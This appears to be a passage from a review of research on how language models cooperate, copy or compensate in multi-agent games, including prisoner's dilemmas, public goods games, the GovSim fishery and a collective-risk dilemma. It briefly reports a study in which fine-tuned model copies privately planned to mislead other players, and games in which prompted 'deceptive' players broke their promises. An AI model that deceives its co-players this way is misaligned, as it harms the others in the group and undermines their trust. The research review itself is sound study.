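Some older models look much more responsive in tournaments with varied partners. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and a player that chose at random. In another tournament, three models played one another, a random player and a script that tried to work out its partner's strategy. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, so players did not know in advance which round would be the last. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the four cooperation probabilities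 a model's "strategic fingerprint". The table shows them for matches with a 10% chance of ending, with reciprocity and persistence calculated from the formulas above:

| Model | Other players | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly scripted | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly scripted | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
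| GPT-4o mini | Mostly models | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly models | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly models | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In four of the five rows, the partner's last move had a larger effect than the player's own. The contrast with the self-play games of Han and colleagues may come from the models, but the games also differed. The tournament prompts assigned no personality, the end of a match was uncertain, and partners that exploit or retaliate give a player more to respond to than a copy of itself does. In the tournaments, a partner that has just defected has often defected before, so a player may be responding to the partner's longer record rather than to its last move. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

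Gemini also adapted to the expected length of a match. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of ending was 10%, in 77% when it was 25% and in only 2% when it was 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% at the same chances. Defecting in very short matches makes sense, because a partner has little time to retaliate. But in those matches Gemini ignored what its partner did and always defected after the first round, even when both players had just cooperated.

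Models can also respond to how closely a partner's choices track their own. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. In controlled comparisons, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Models that had seemed to treat copies of themselves as special were therefore responding to the expected similarity of choices, not to the partner's identity.

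Similarity could matter if a player treats its own choice as a sign of what its partner will do. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability q, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The player then expects 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q from defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Standard game theory still recommends defecting in a single round, because the player's choice does not cause the partner's. Either way, a player can reason from similarity before it has seen any moves, so the result is evidence of adaptation to an expected partner, not of copying an observed one.

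Cuhel and colleagues also found that models differed markedly in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner in repeated games. Using only 5 to 10 scenarios per model, the researchers could predict about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in other scenarios. Models therefore seem to have fairly stable habits, which may include how they respond to a partner.

### From the partner's move to the player's own

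To respond to a partner, a player has to read the record of moves, predict what the partner will do, and use that prediction when choosing its own move. It can fail at any of these steps.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for a model's expectation of its partner's move in its activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing a prompt. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with two actions and random payoffs against a partner that chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict the partner's probabilities from the activations just before the model chose its move, and they also asked the models to state those probabilities. The probe's predictions, which the researchers call internal beliefs, were more accurate than the models' stated probabilities.

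The models would have earned more in about 95% of games by best-responding to these internal beliefs. That percentage includes games with tiny gains, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama achieved about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Acting on its internal beliefs would have achieved 96% of the rest.

This doesn't quite show that Llama held a good belief about its partner and ignored it. When a partner's habits are fixed, a formula trained on the plain list of moves predicts them almost as well as the probe does, so the internal belief may be little more than a tally of past moves. Also, when payoffs are drawn independently at random, about half of all games have one action that is better whatever the partner does, and a bad choice in those games has nothing to do with the partner. The models also favoured whichever action was labelled A. But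 they would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated, so they were failing to use information they could put into words. Huynh and colleagues found a similar gap in the collective-risk game, where some models could say which choice earned more but did not make it.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the internal beliefs affected moves by altering the activations to represent a different partner. The models' play shifted in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the beliefs did affect moves, but not reliably. The beliefs also became less responsive in longer games. In games where the partner could be one of two types, the researchers compared each change in belief with the change that probability theory prescribes. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer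 commercial model, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

The three open models had to reply with a single letter. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights, which reasoned in writing before each move. It played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted partners. The researchers cut off the reasoning after every sentence and asked the model what type of partner it faced and which move it would make. This table shows how often it identified the partner, and the average probability it gave to the best move, before and after reasoning:

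| Partner | Identified before | Identified after | Best move before | Best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Moves at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Defects forever after one defection | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Against the partner that always defects, the model identified its partner's type from the start but rarely favoured the best move until it had reasoned. This is the same gap between belief and action that Sobotka and colleagues found, and written reasoning closed it. Changes in the model's answer about the partner also predicted later changes in its chosen move better than changes in its move predicted later changes in its answer. However, the model could choose the best move without a correct belief. It seldom recognised the random partner but tended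 to defect when unsure, and defecting is the best move against a partner that doesn't respond to the model's moves.

Reasoning made the model's choices worse only against tit-for-tat. With a 70% chance of another round, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average, while one who always defects earns about 7.3. But once the model defected, tit-for-tat copied it, and defections began to fill the record. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, so after ten rounds of mutual defection it looked the same as it would with a partner that always defects. Only a cooperative move could have revealed the difference. The model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a partner that always defects, and kept defecting.

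The record does not explain all of the model's wrong identifications. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified its partner correctly earlier in its reasoning. When it kept the correct identification, it tended to cooperate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that the model expressed doubt less often as the game went on, whether or not it was right about its partner.

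Why a player fails to respond to its partner's last move therefore depends on whether it reasons before moving. Models that answer at once often form a usable prediction of what their partner will do but fail to act on it. The model that reasoned first mostly acted on its prediction, and its worst mistakes came from misjudging a partner that was reacting to it. Any of the other players in a mixed-model group may react this way, so a player can mistake the effects of its own moves for its partners' habits.

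## Mixed groups that converge on the majority's behaviour

In groups larger than a pair, a player faces a majority rather than a single partner. Seyedin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model plays differently depending on who it plays with. In their experiments, a model gave nothing when grouped with copies of itself that could not send messages, but nearly everything when grouped with four other models. However, players in the mixed groups could send messages, and most of these groups had a manager, so the partners' moves were only one of several things that differed.

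### The Hierarchical Game

Seyedin and colleagues' Hierarchical Game is the five-player public goods game described earlier, played for 20 rounds with or without messages and a manager. The manager, who is one of the five players, sees each player's contribution, while the other four, the workers, see only the total. After each round the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker 3. If the manager is elected, the group votes every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private offers.

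The six models were already quite different in self-play. The table shows their average contributions out of 20 tokens, without a manager:

| Model | No messages | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Seyedin and colleagues then formed six mixed groups, each leaving out one of the six models. With messages and an elected manager, players in all six groups cooperated in 99–100% of their moves. Among four cooperative models, Qwen contributed in every round and gave 18.96 tokens on average.

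The same six groups also played without a manager. The group without Qwen still cooperated in 99.5% of moves, but the five groups with Qwen fell to between 80.5% and 90%. In every group with both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20. A seventh group, of one Qwen player and four Claude players, held at 99.5%.

Seyedin and colleagues interpret this as "social norm contagion", in which the majority's norm overrides a model's own habits. They argue that a group can contain one defector in five without a manager, but not two.

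### What changed Qwen's play

The 0% that makes Qwen's conversion look so dramatic comes from silent self-play. Other conditions are closer to those of the mixed groups:

| Qwen's group | Manager | Messages | Qwen's cooperation | Qwen's average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen | None | No | 0% | 0 |
| Five Qwen | None | Yes | 62% | 5.7 |
| Four Qwen workers | Grok | Yes | 95% | 19.0 |
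| One Qwen, four cooperative models | Elected | Yes | 100% | 19.0 |
| One Qwen, four cooperative models | None | Yes | At least 27.5% | At least 5.5 |
| One Qwen, four Claude | None | Yes | At least 97.5% | At least 17.5 |

The minimums in the last two rows follow from the group averages, assuming the other four players gave the maximum.

When a group has a manager, Qwen hardly needs a cooperative majority, because the manager alone accounts for most of the result. Four Qwen workers under a Grok manager gave as much as one Qwen player did among four cooperative models. The manager in those games never punished or rewarded anyone, so the possibility of punishment, or the manager's own messages and contributions, must have been enough. Groups with three Claude and two Qwen players under an elected manager cooperated in 80–92% of moves, no better than the 88% in groups that mixed only Grok and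 Qwen.

In the games without a manager, messages account for part of the result. They raised Qwen's cooperation in self-play from 0% to 62%, so the mixed groups should be compared with 62%. Qwen's cooperation was well above that in the group with four Claude players, so playing with Claude made a large difference there. But Claude players also write different messages from Qwen players, so the difference may come from what they wrote rather than what they gave.

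The group of one Qwen player and four different cooperative models is harder to explain by contagion. It also had only one defector in five, but its cooperation was 85.5%. Qwen may have given as little as 5.5 tokens, about what it gave among copies of itself. Either four cooperators are not always enough to keep Qwen cooperating, or some of them also stopped contributing.

The same group shows a clearer sign of influence on GPT-4o. Players contributed in 85.5% of moves and could give at most 20 tokens, so the average contribution could not exceed 17.1. The reported average is exactly 17.1, which means that practically every contribution was the full 20. In self-play with the same kinds of message, GPT-4o contributed in every round and gave 10 tokens on average. It must have changed its behaviour in the mixed group, and its own payoff doesn't explain any increase in its contributions.

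The other players in its group also seem to have changed Grok's play, but away from the majority's. Grok counts as a defector only because of its games without messages; with messages, it gave 19 tokens among copies of itself. Its contributions declined only modestly in groups without Qwen, but drifted to zero in groups with Qwen, even though the other three players generally cooperated. Giving nothing is also the best response, so Grok may have copied Qwen, punished it or stopped contributing to a free-rider's payoff.

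Seyedin and colleagues argue that observed behaviour must have brought Qwen into line, because players saw only anonymous labels and not the models' names. But players still saw the messages, which could also have influenced Qwen. And since workers saw only the total contribution, they usually could not tell what most of the others had done. They could tell when the total was near its maximum of 100, which required everyone to give 20. Copying therefore remains possible in the four-Claude group, where the total was usually close to 100.

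The measure of cooperation also makes the groups look more alike than they were, because it counts any positive contribution as cooperation. A player who gave one token per round would score 100%. The six managed groups all scored 99–100%, but their average contributions ranged from 14.85 to 19.85 tokens. This range undermines the claim that all six groups converged on the same behaviour. Qwen's change is not just an effect of the measure, because its contributions rose as well.

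Finally, there were few games. Conditions that mixed different models without a manager had two trials instead of the usual five, as did those with a Grok manager. Two of the experiments include the same silent self-play condition, but DeepSeek cooperated in 64% of moves in one and 97% in the other, and Gemini in 96% and 55.5%. The mixed groups differ by at most 19 points, so gaps of 33 and 40 points between identical conditions make those differences very uncertain. The difference between Qwen's 5.7 tokens and its 17.5 or more is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be replicated.

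Seyedin and colleagues also compare the convergence to conditional cooperation in people. But in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a simulated conditional cooperator's contributions fell from 48% to 7% of its endowment over the rounds. Contributions declined for only one of the eleven language models with complete results, and seven ended higher than they began. A model that gives more in generous company may therefore be responding differently from a human conditional cooperator.

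### A shared fishery

An earlier experiment, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), recorded what individual players did before and after they talked. It used GovSim, a simulation in which five players fish from one lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, all players choose their catches privately, then see everyone's catch and talk. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Five players can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake every month indefinitely.

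Five DeepSeek-V3 players did almost exactly that and lasted all 12 months. Five GPT-4o-mini players took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, before they had a chance to talk. Curvo and colleagues then mixed the two models. If each model's first catch is the same as in self-play, the state of the lake in month 2 follows from the group's composition:

| DeepSeek-V3 players | GPT-4o-mini players | Tons in month 2 | Sustainable catch per player | Average months survived |
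|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 8 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | – | 1.0 |

The lake's survival alone does not show whether GPT-4o-mini changed its behaviour or was merely outnumbered. With four DeepSeek players taking 10 tons each and one GPT-4o-mini player taking 20, the lake would have collapsed in month 3 if nobody had adjusted. But the DeepSeek players could have saved it by cutting their own catches to about 5 tons each.

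GPT-4o-mini did change its individual catches. In a published example from the 4-to-1 groups, it took 20 tons in the first month while the other four took 10 each. The DeepSeek players proposed a limit of 10 tons, and in the second month GPT-4o-mini took 10. One DeepSeek player also went down to 6. Curvo and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini players cut their catches in the 3-to-2 groups as well, but those games lasted 3, 4 and 12 months.

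In the 2-to-3 groups, the first harvest did most of the damage before the players could influence one another. If it took 80 tons, only 40 were available in the second month, and a limit of 10 tons per player would already have been too high. The collapse is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o-mini resisted its partners.

A player can follow the majority without saving the group. In another mixture, one GPT-4o-mini player joined four players running GPT-4-turbo, which survived all 12 months in self-play. The GPT-4o-mini player again overfished first and then cut back, but these groups lasted only 3.7 months on average. A group would last about that long if every player took 10 tons a month from the second month onwards, because the lake would fall from 80 tons to 60 and then 20, and run out in month 4.

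GPT-4o-mini might have changed its behaviour because it learned what catch was sustainable, rather than by copying the other players. In another condition, every player's prompt included the largest catch per player that would not shrink next month's stock. Groups of five GPT-4o-mini players, with no other model present, then took 10 tons each and lasted all 12 months. The DeepSeek players' proposal gave their partner much the same information. They had also just taken 10 tons each, so GPT-4o-mini could have got that number from either their messages or their catches.

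A single deviant in GovSim does not always adopt the majority's behaviour. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative towards others. None of the 15 groups that combined four reference players with one copy trained on the exploitative version lasted 12 months, compared with 14 of 15 when the copy was trained on the helpful version. In the failed groups, the deviant had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. The collapses don't show that the other players copied the deviant, because one player can take enough fish to ruin the lake.

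### One deviant among three

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested single deviants with and without messages. All four players were Gemma 3 12B, so the groups did not mix models. Instead, the prompt made players neutral, benevolent or deceptive. In each of 30 rounds, players either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Harvesters shared the apples equally, and cleaners got nothing. It took two cleaners per round to stop the waste from growing, and too much waste reduced the harvest for everyone.

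If a deviant adopted the behaviour of the other three, it would earn about as much as they did. The payoffs per round were:

| Deviant and residents | Silent: deviant | Silent: each resident | Messages: deviant | Messages: each resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 1.86 | 2.64 | 0.79 | 3.32 |
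| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |

In the first three rows, the gap between the deviant's behaviour and the residents' was wider when they could talk. The residents did not copy the deceptive player's harvesting either. They cleaned in 62–63% of rounds without messages and in 71–78% with them. The deceptive player had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The residents thus moved towards the cleaning it promised rather than the harvesting it did, though they may also have been making up for the cleaning it left undone.

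Only the neutral player seems to have joined the majority. Without messages, it earned more than twice as much as its benevolent partners, so seeing their moves was not enough to make it join them. With messages, it earned less than they did, which suggests that it took on more of the cleaning. The personas limit what these games can show about different models, because the prompt repeated them every round and so gave players outside the majority a constant reason not to change.

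Mixed groups can also fail to converge in a game like this. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning a river for four other models, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

### Separating moves from messages

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tried to separate the effect of persuasion from that of example by preventing a player from arguing. In their game, two teams of five play a prisoner's dilemma, and each team discusses its next move before deciding by majority vote. Teams of five Qwen3-14B players cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Cooperation rose to 62% when one player had been trained on cooperative arguments, but only to 38% when that player could say only how it would vote. Hsing and colleagues conclude that cooperation spreads through persuasion rather than through the example of a cooperative teammate.

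The voting rule complicates this conclusion. Suppose each untrained player votes to cooperate 36% of the time, independently of the others. A team of five then cooperates in about 25% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a player who always votes to cooperate raises this to about 45%, even if the others vote as before. Teams with four trained players cooperated in only 50% of rounds when the trained players could not argue, although four cooperative votes out of five always win. Either the restriction changed the trained players' own votes or the figure includes the opposing team. Arguments probably mattered, since untrained teammates switched towards cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times after hearing one trained player. But the test does not show that example alone has no effect.

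Language-model players may imitate their partners even when they can't exchange messages. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ten players shared a public goods game without messages for ten rounds. Up to two of them followed a script and contributed everything they had. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3. Without scripted partners, the share of wealth that players contributed fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One scripted partner almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. But these partners also made everyone richer, so players may have kept contributing because they were doing well.

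The change did not persist when Hu and colleagues then told players that they faced nine strangers in a single round. Those who had played with scripted contributors generally gave no more than those who had not, which fits a response to the current group better than a norm that players had adopted. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) use "contagion" for changes in answers to personality questionnaires rather than in moves. They gave models the questionnaires before and after three-player games with conversation. Llama 3.3 70B's agreeableness score fell by 17 points among players with the same prompt and by 32 when one partner was malicious and the other benevolent, while gpt-oss-120b's did not change.

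An experiment on Qwen could separate the two influences directly. One Qwen player would sit with four scripted partners and no manager. The partners would give either 5 or 20 tokens every round, and they would either stay silent or send the messages that Claude players wrote in the original games. The possible explanations then predict different contributions from Qwen:

| Partners | If Qwen copies moves | If Qwen follows messages | If Qwen needs both |
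|---|---|---|---|
| Give 5, silent | Low | Low | Low |
| Give 20, silent | High | Low | Low |
| Give 5, Claude's messages | Low | High | Low |
| Give 20, Claude's messages | High | High | High |

Comparing silent self-play with the four-Claude group is like comparing only the first and last rows, where all three explanations predict the same result. Testing the silent rows requires only scripted partners like those Huynh and colleagues used.

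The rows with messages need more care. Claude's messages may mention past contributions, which would reveal moves that the script has changed, so the experimenter would have to remove those references. Qwen may also stop believing partners who promise 20 tokens and keep giving 5, so it would be better to test single rounds, using saved histories in which the partners have not yet broken a promise. Half of the games should show individual contributions instead of only the total, in case Qwen copies particular players rather than the average. If Qwen gives much more when silent partners give 20 than when they give 5, their moves alone are enough to change its play, whether through imitation or reciprocity. If it gives little in both cases, the four Claude players must have changed its play at least partly through their messages.

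## Models that keep their habits or give less when others give more

Huynh and colleagues ran a test similar to the silent half of that experiment, using their collective-risk dilemma. In that game, six players start with 40 units each and must together contribute 120 over ten rounds, or they lose whatever they have left with probability p. The researchers placed one model with five silent scripted partners. A model that imitated its partners would contribute almost nothing when they contributed nothing, and almost 4 units per round when they each contributed 4. None of the five models tested came close to doing both.

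### When reaching the target pays

Suppose a group wants the highest average earnings. Units above 120 buy nothing, and neither do payments into a pool that ends short, so only two plans make sense. If the players pay exactly 120 between them, each keeps 20 on average for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40 × (1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is at least as good when

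20 ≥ 40 × (1 − p), which means p ≥ ½

The same threshold applies to players that maximize only their own payoff. If the pool is on course for exactly 120, a player whose share is x keeps 40 − x by paying it. If the player pays any less, the group misses the target, so its best alternative is to pay nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if x is at most 40p. Six such shares can add up to 120 only if 240p is at least 120, so p must again be at least ½. The shares can be unequal. At p = 0.9, for example, one player could pay 10 and the other five 22 each, and no player would gain by changing its total. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to pay at any p below 1, because a single player can add at most 40.

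If p is below 1, a player who pays less than another in the same group always earns more on average. All six players face the same pool and the same lottery, so their average earnings differ only because of their own payments. If player A pays 2 units less than player B, A ends up 2 units ahead when the group reaches the target and 2 × (1 − p) units ahead on average when it misses.

But a player can earn more than its partners and still do badly. Suppose p is 0.9, five players pay 20 each, and the sixth skips its last payment and pays 18. The pool stops at 118, so the sixth player ends with 2.2 units on average and its partners with 2.0 each. If it had made the last payment, all six would have kept 20.

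Under these payoffs, a player often does best by giving less when others give more. At p = 0.9, if the other five players pay 100 in total, the sixth player's best response is to pay 20. If they pay 110, it is to pay 10, and if they pay 120, it is to pay nothing. Each one-unit rise in the others' average adds five units to the pool, so the best response falls by five units. This gives a slope of −5 in this range, compared with +1 for a copier. If the others pay 80 or less, reaching the target costs the sixth player more than it is worth, so the best response is again to pay nothing.

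### Payments that ignore the risk

In self-play, most models paid about the same amount at every risk level. The table shows the average total paid per player under the basic prompt and under a prompt saying that only the player's own final cash matters. The best total for a group that splits the payments equally is 0 at the two lower risks and 20 at the highest.

| Model | Basic, p = 0 | Basic, p = 0.1 | Basic, p = 0.9 | Own cash, p = 0 | Own cash, p = 0.1 | Own cash, p = 0.9 |
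|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Paying 20 at p = 0.1 could be reasonable for a very cautious player, who might prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. But caution can't explain payments at p = 0, where a player keeps its remaining money whether or not the group reaches the target. Four of the five models still paid at p = 0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. People respond to the risk much more than these models did. In the experiment that introduced this game, half of the human groups met the target when p was 0.9, but none did when it was 0.1.

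These payments are defaults that depend on both the model and the prompt. The basic prompt mentions twice that the target is 2 per player per round. When Huynh and colleagues deleted those hints, Gemini still paid 20, which can be calculated from the target, but Qwen's average at low and high risk rose from 18.4 to 34.7. Qwen's groups then reached the target in every game but earned less than before because they overpaid. The statement about the player's own cash stopped most payments at zero risk, but only Luna then paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

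### Scripted partners

A player with a strong default may still adjust to its partners. The fairest test is how it plays while the outcome is still open. When all five partners pay 4, the pool reaches the target of 120 by round 6 at the latest. When they all pay 0, the target is out of reach after round 6 or 7, even if everyone then pays the maximum. The next table shows what each model paid per round until the outcome was settled, calculated from the study's totals. For partners who pay 2, it gives the average over the whole game.

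| Player | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier that opens with 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Grok gave about 3 per round regardless of its partners. Gemini stayed near its usual 2, giving slightly less when its partners gave more. Qwen gave the most when its partners gave nothing, as if to make up for them, although no single player can fill that gap. Luna gave less when its partners were generous. Only Claude's contributions rose across all three columns, with a slope of about 0.27. This could be weak imitation or reciprocity, but part of the rise may come from Claude giving up on the target when its partners gave too little for the group to reach it.

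Totals for the whole game are easier to misread as copying. Claude, Gemini and Luna all paid more in total when their partners paid 2 than when they paid 0, but Gemini's and Luna's totals fell when their partners paid 4. Gemini's average went from 13.9 to 20.0 and then to 10.9, and Luna's went from 8.5 to 20.0 and then to 4.5. Gemini kept close to its usual payments and stopped once paying could no longer change anything, while Luna cut back earlier. After the outcome was certain, Gemini paid at most 0.2 units per game, Luna paid none and Claude paid at most 1.1. Qwen paid another 8 to 12 units and Grok another 11 to 16, which no belief about their partners could justify if the only aim was money.

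The models therefore did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues compared how much of the variation in each model's total came from its partners' script and how much came from the risk. For every model except Grok, the script accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation, and risk, including any difference it made to the script's effect, accounted for at most 5%. Risk would account for half of the variation for a player that always picked the best response. Grok's total depended mainly on its own opening payment, which it chose before seeing anyone else move.

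The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 they paid exactly 20 in total. Paying 20 in total was optimal in 300 of the games. In the other 700, the only optimal choice was to pay nothing, which no model ever did. This measure is somewhat harsh, because a player that doesn't know its partners follow a script may reasonably pay for a few rounds to see what they do. But that doesn't justify the payments models made after the outcome was certain.

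The study also tested how well simple rules predict each model's moves, using 28,400 decisions per model. For every model, some other rule predicted moves better than copying the group's last average. Copying predicted 95% of Gemini's moves, while "always pay 2" predicted 96% and "pay 2 until the outcome is certain, then stop" predicted 99%. For Qwen, copying predicted 84%, and "pay 2, then skip the last round" predicted 94%. Luna and Grok were most predictable from their own previous move. When most players pay 2 most of the time, nearly any rule that predicts 2 will do well, so even Gemini's 95% is not strong evidence of imitation.

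### Mixed groups

The same responses appear when the generous partners are real models. The next table gives the average total of each model as more of the other seats go to Grok:

| Grok players in the group | Claude | Gemini | Luna | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
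| 5 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 20.8 |

Copiers would have contributed more in each row than in the one above. Three of the four models contributed less, which is compensation. Claude and Gemini made about nine tenths of their reduction after the pool had reached its target of 120. Until then they contributed almost exactly 2 per round, so they were following their default and stopping once the target was met. Luna held back mostly while the pool was still short, leaving Grok to fill it. Only Qwen moved in Grok's direction, and it did not do so steadily. Qwen also contributed its highest totals beside scripted partners who gave nothing, so copying is a poor general description of its play.

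Compensation helps a player whose partners overpay, but it can fail when every player compensates. In the last round, Luna skipped its payment in 2% of cases when the group needed it, but in 53% when the other five could reach the target by paying 2 each. Six Luna players reached the target in 92% of games when they entered the last round exactly on schedule, with 108 in the pool. When they entered it ahead of schedule, each had reason to leave the last payment to someone else, and too many did, so they reached the target in only 27% of 26 games.

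Groups with rigid defaults fail for a different reason. Six Gemini players succeeded in every game, but replacing one with Qwen cut that to 11 games in 30. When the pool held 108 before the last round, Qwen paid nothing in 92% of decisions, while Gemini paid nothing in 0.1%. The Gemini players could not have predicted this from that game's record, because Qwen had paid 2 like everyone else, and they could not react in the last round because all players move at once. Groups of five Claude players or five Grok players with one Qwen each succeeded in all 30 games because they had paid enough extra to cover the shortfall. Five Luna players with one Qwen had paid little extra and succeeded in 9 of 30.

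Qwen's habit of paying 0 in the last round was the main cause of failure across the mixed groups. Of the 385 groups that missed the target, 323 contained a Qwen player. If every Qwen player that paid 0 in the last round had paid 2 instead, with the other players' moves unchanged, 298 of those 323 would have succeeded. A generous player could make up for Qwen's habit. Groups of one Grok player and five Qwen players reached the target in 25 of 30 games.

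The researchers chose how many seats each model had, so the differences between rows are better evidence than the association with Grok's opening payments discussed earlier. But each model's players sat in a fixed block of neighbouring seats, so composition and seat position changed together. Each condition had only ten games, and the scripted and mixed games used just the basic prompt, which names an equal share. The five models are the kind companies might run in large numbers, and the Qwen and Grok versions did not reason at length before moving. Huynh and colleagues limit their conclusions to these models and this game.

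### Adjusting to a total when moves are hidden

Players can also respond to one another when they cannot see anyone else's move. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had groups of 2 to 17 players try to match a hidden number. Each round, every player privately submits a number, and the group wins if the sum equals the hidden number. All players then get the same feedback, either a direction ("too low") or an exact error ("too low by 10"). They have 15 rounds per game and play ten games in a row. Players know their own past numbers but not anyone else's, so they cannot copy one another.

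Each player has to correct only its share of the error. Suppose two players both submit 25 and the target is 60, so the sum is too low by 10. If each adds 5, they win. If each adds 10, the sum is 70, and if each then takes away 10, they are back at 50. More generally, if the players together change the sum by s times the error, the error that remains is

(1 − s) × the old error

A group with s = 1 corrects its whole error and hits the target. In the exact-feedback games, s averaged about 0.77 for people, which left about a quarter of the error. It averaged 1.39 for groups of language models, so they overshot by more than a third of the error. Small groups of Meta's Llama 3.3 had an s of about 1.8, and their error changed direction each round and shrank only slowly.

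Mixing models made this worse when the feedback was exact. Groups of two or three players with different models needed 13.8 rounds on average, counting an unsolved game as 15, compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for groups with a single model. The fastest single-model groups had the advantage of a prompt that asked them to reason step by step, but single-model groups without that request were still clearly faster than mixed groups, at 7.2 to 11.3 rounds. With directional feedback, mixed groups needed 8.4 rounds and were no slower than single-model groups, so mixing models is not harmful in itself.

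The mixed groups solved only 14% of their small exact-feedback games, but in the rest they finished just 1.5 away from the target on average. The last unit is hard because players can't split it. If two players hear that they are too low by 1, one has to add 1 while the other keeps the same number. Some people kept the same number for a whole game, including 19% of players in the largest groups, but no language-model player did so in any condition. Most language-model players changed their number almost every round, and unlike people, they did not reliably get faster over the ten games.

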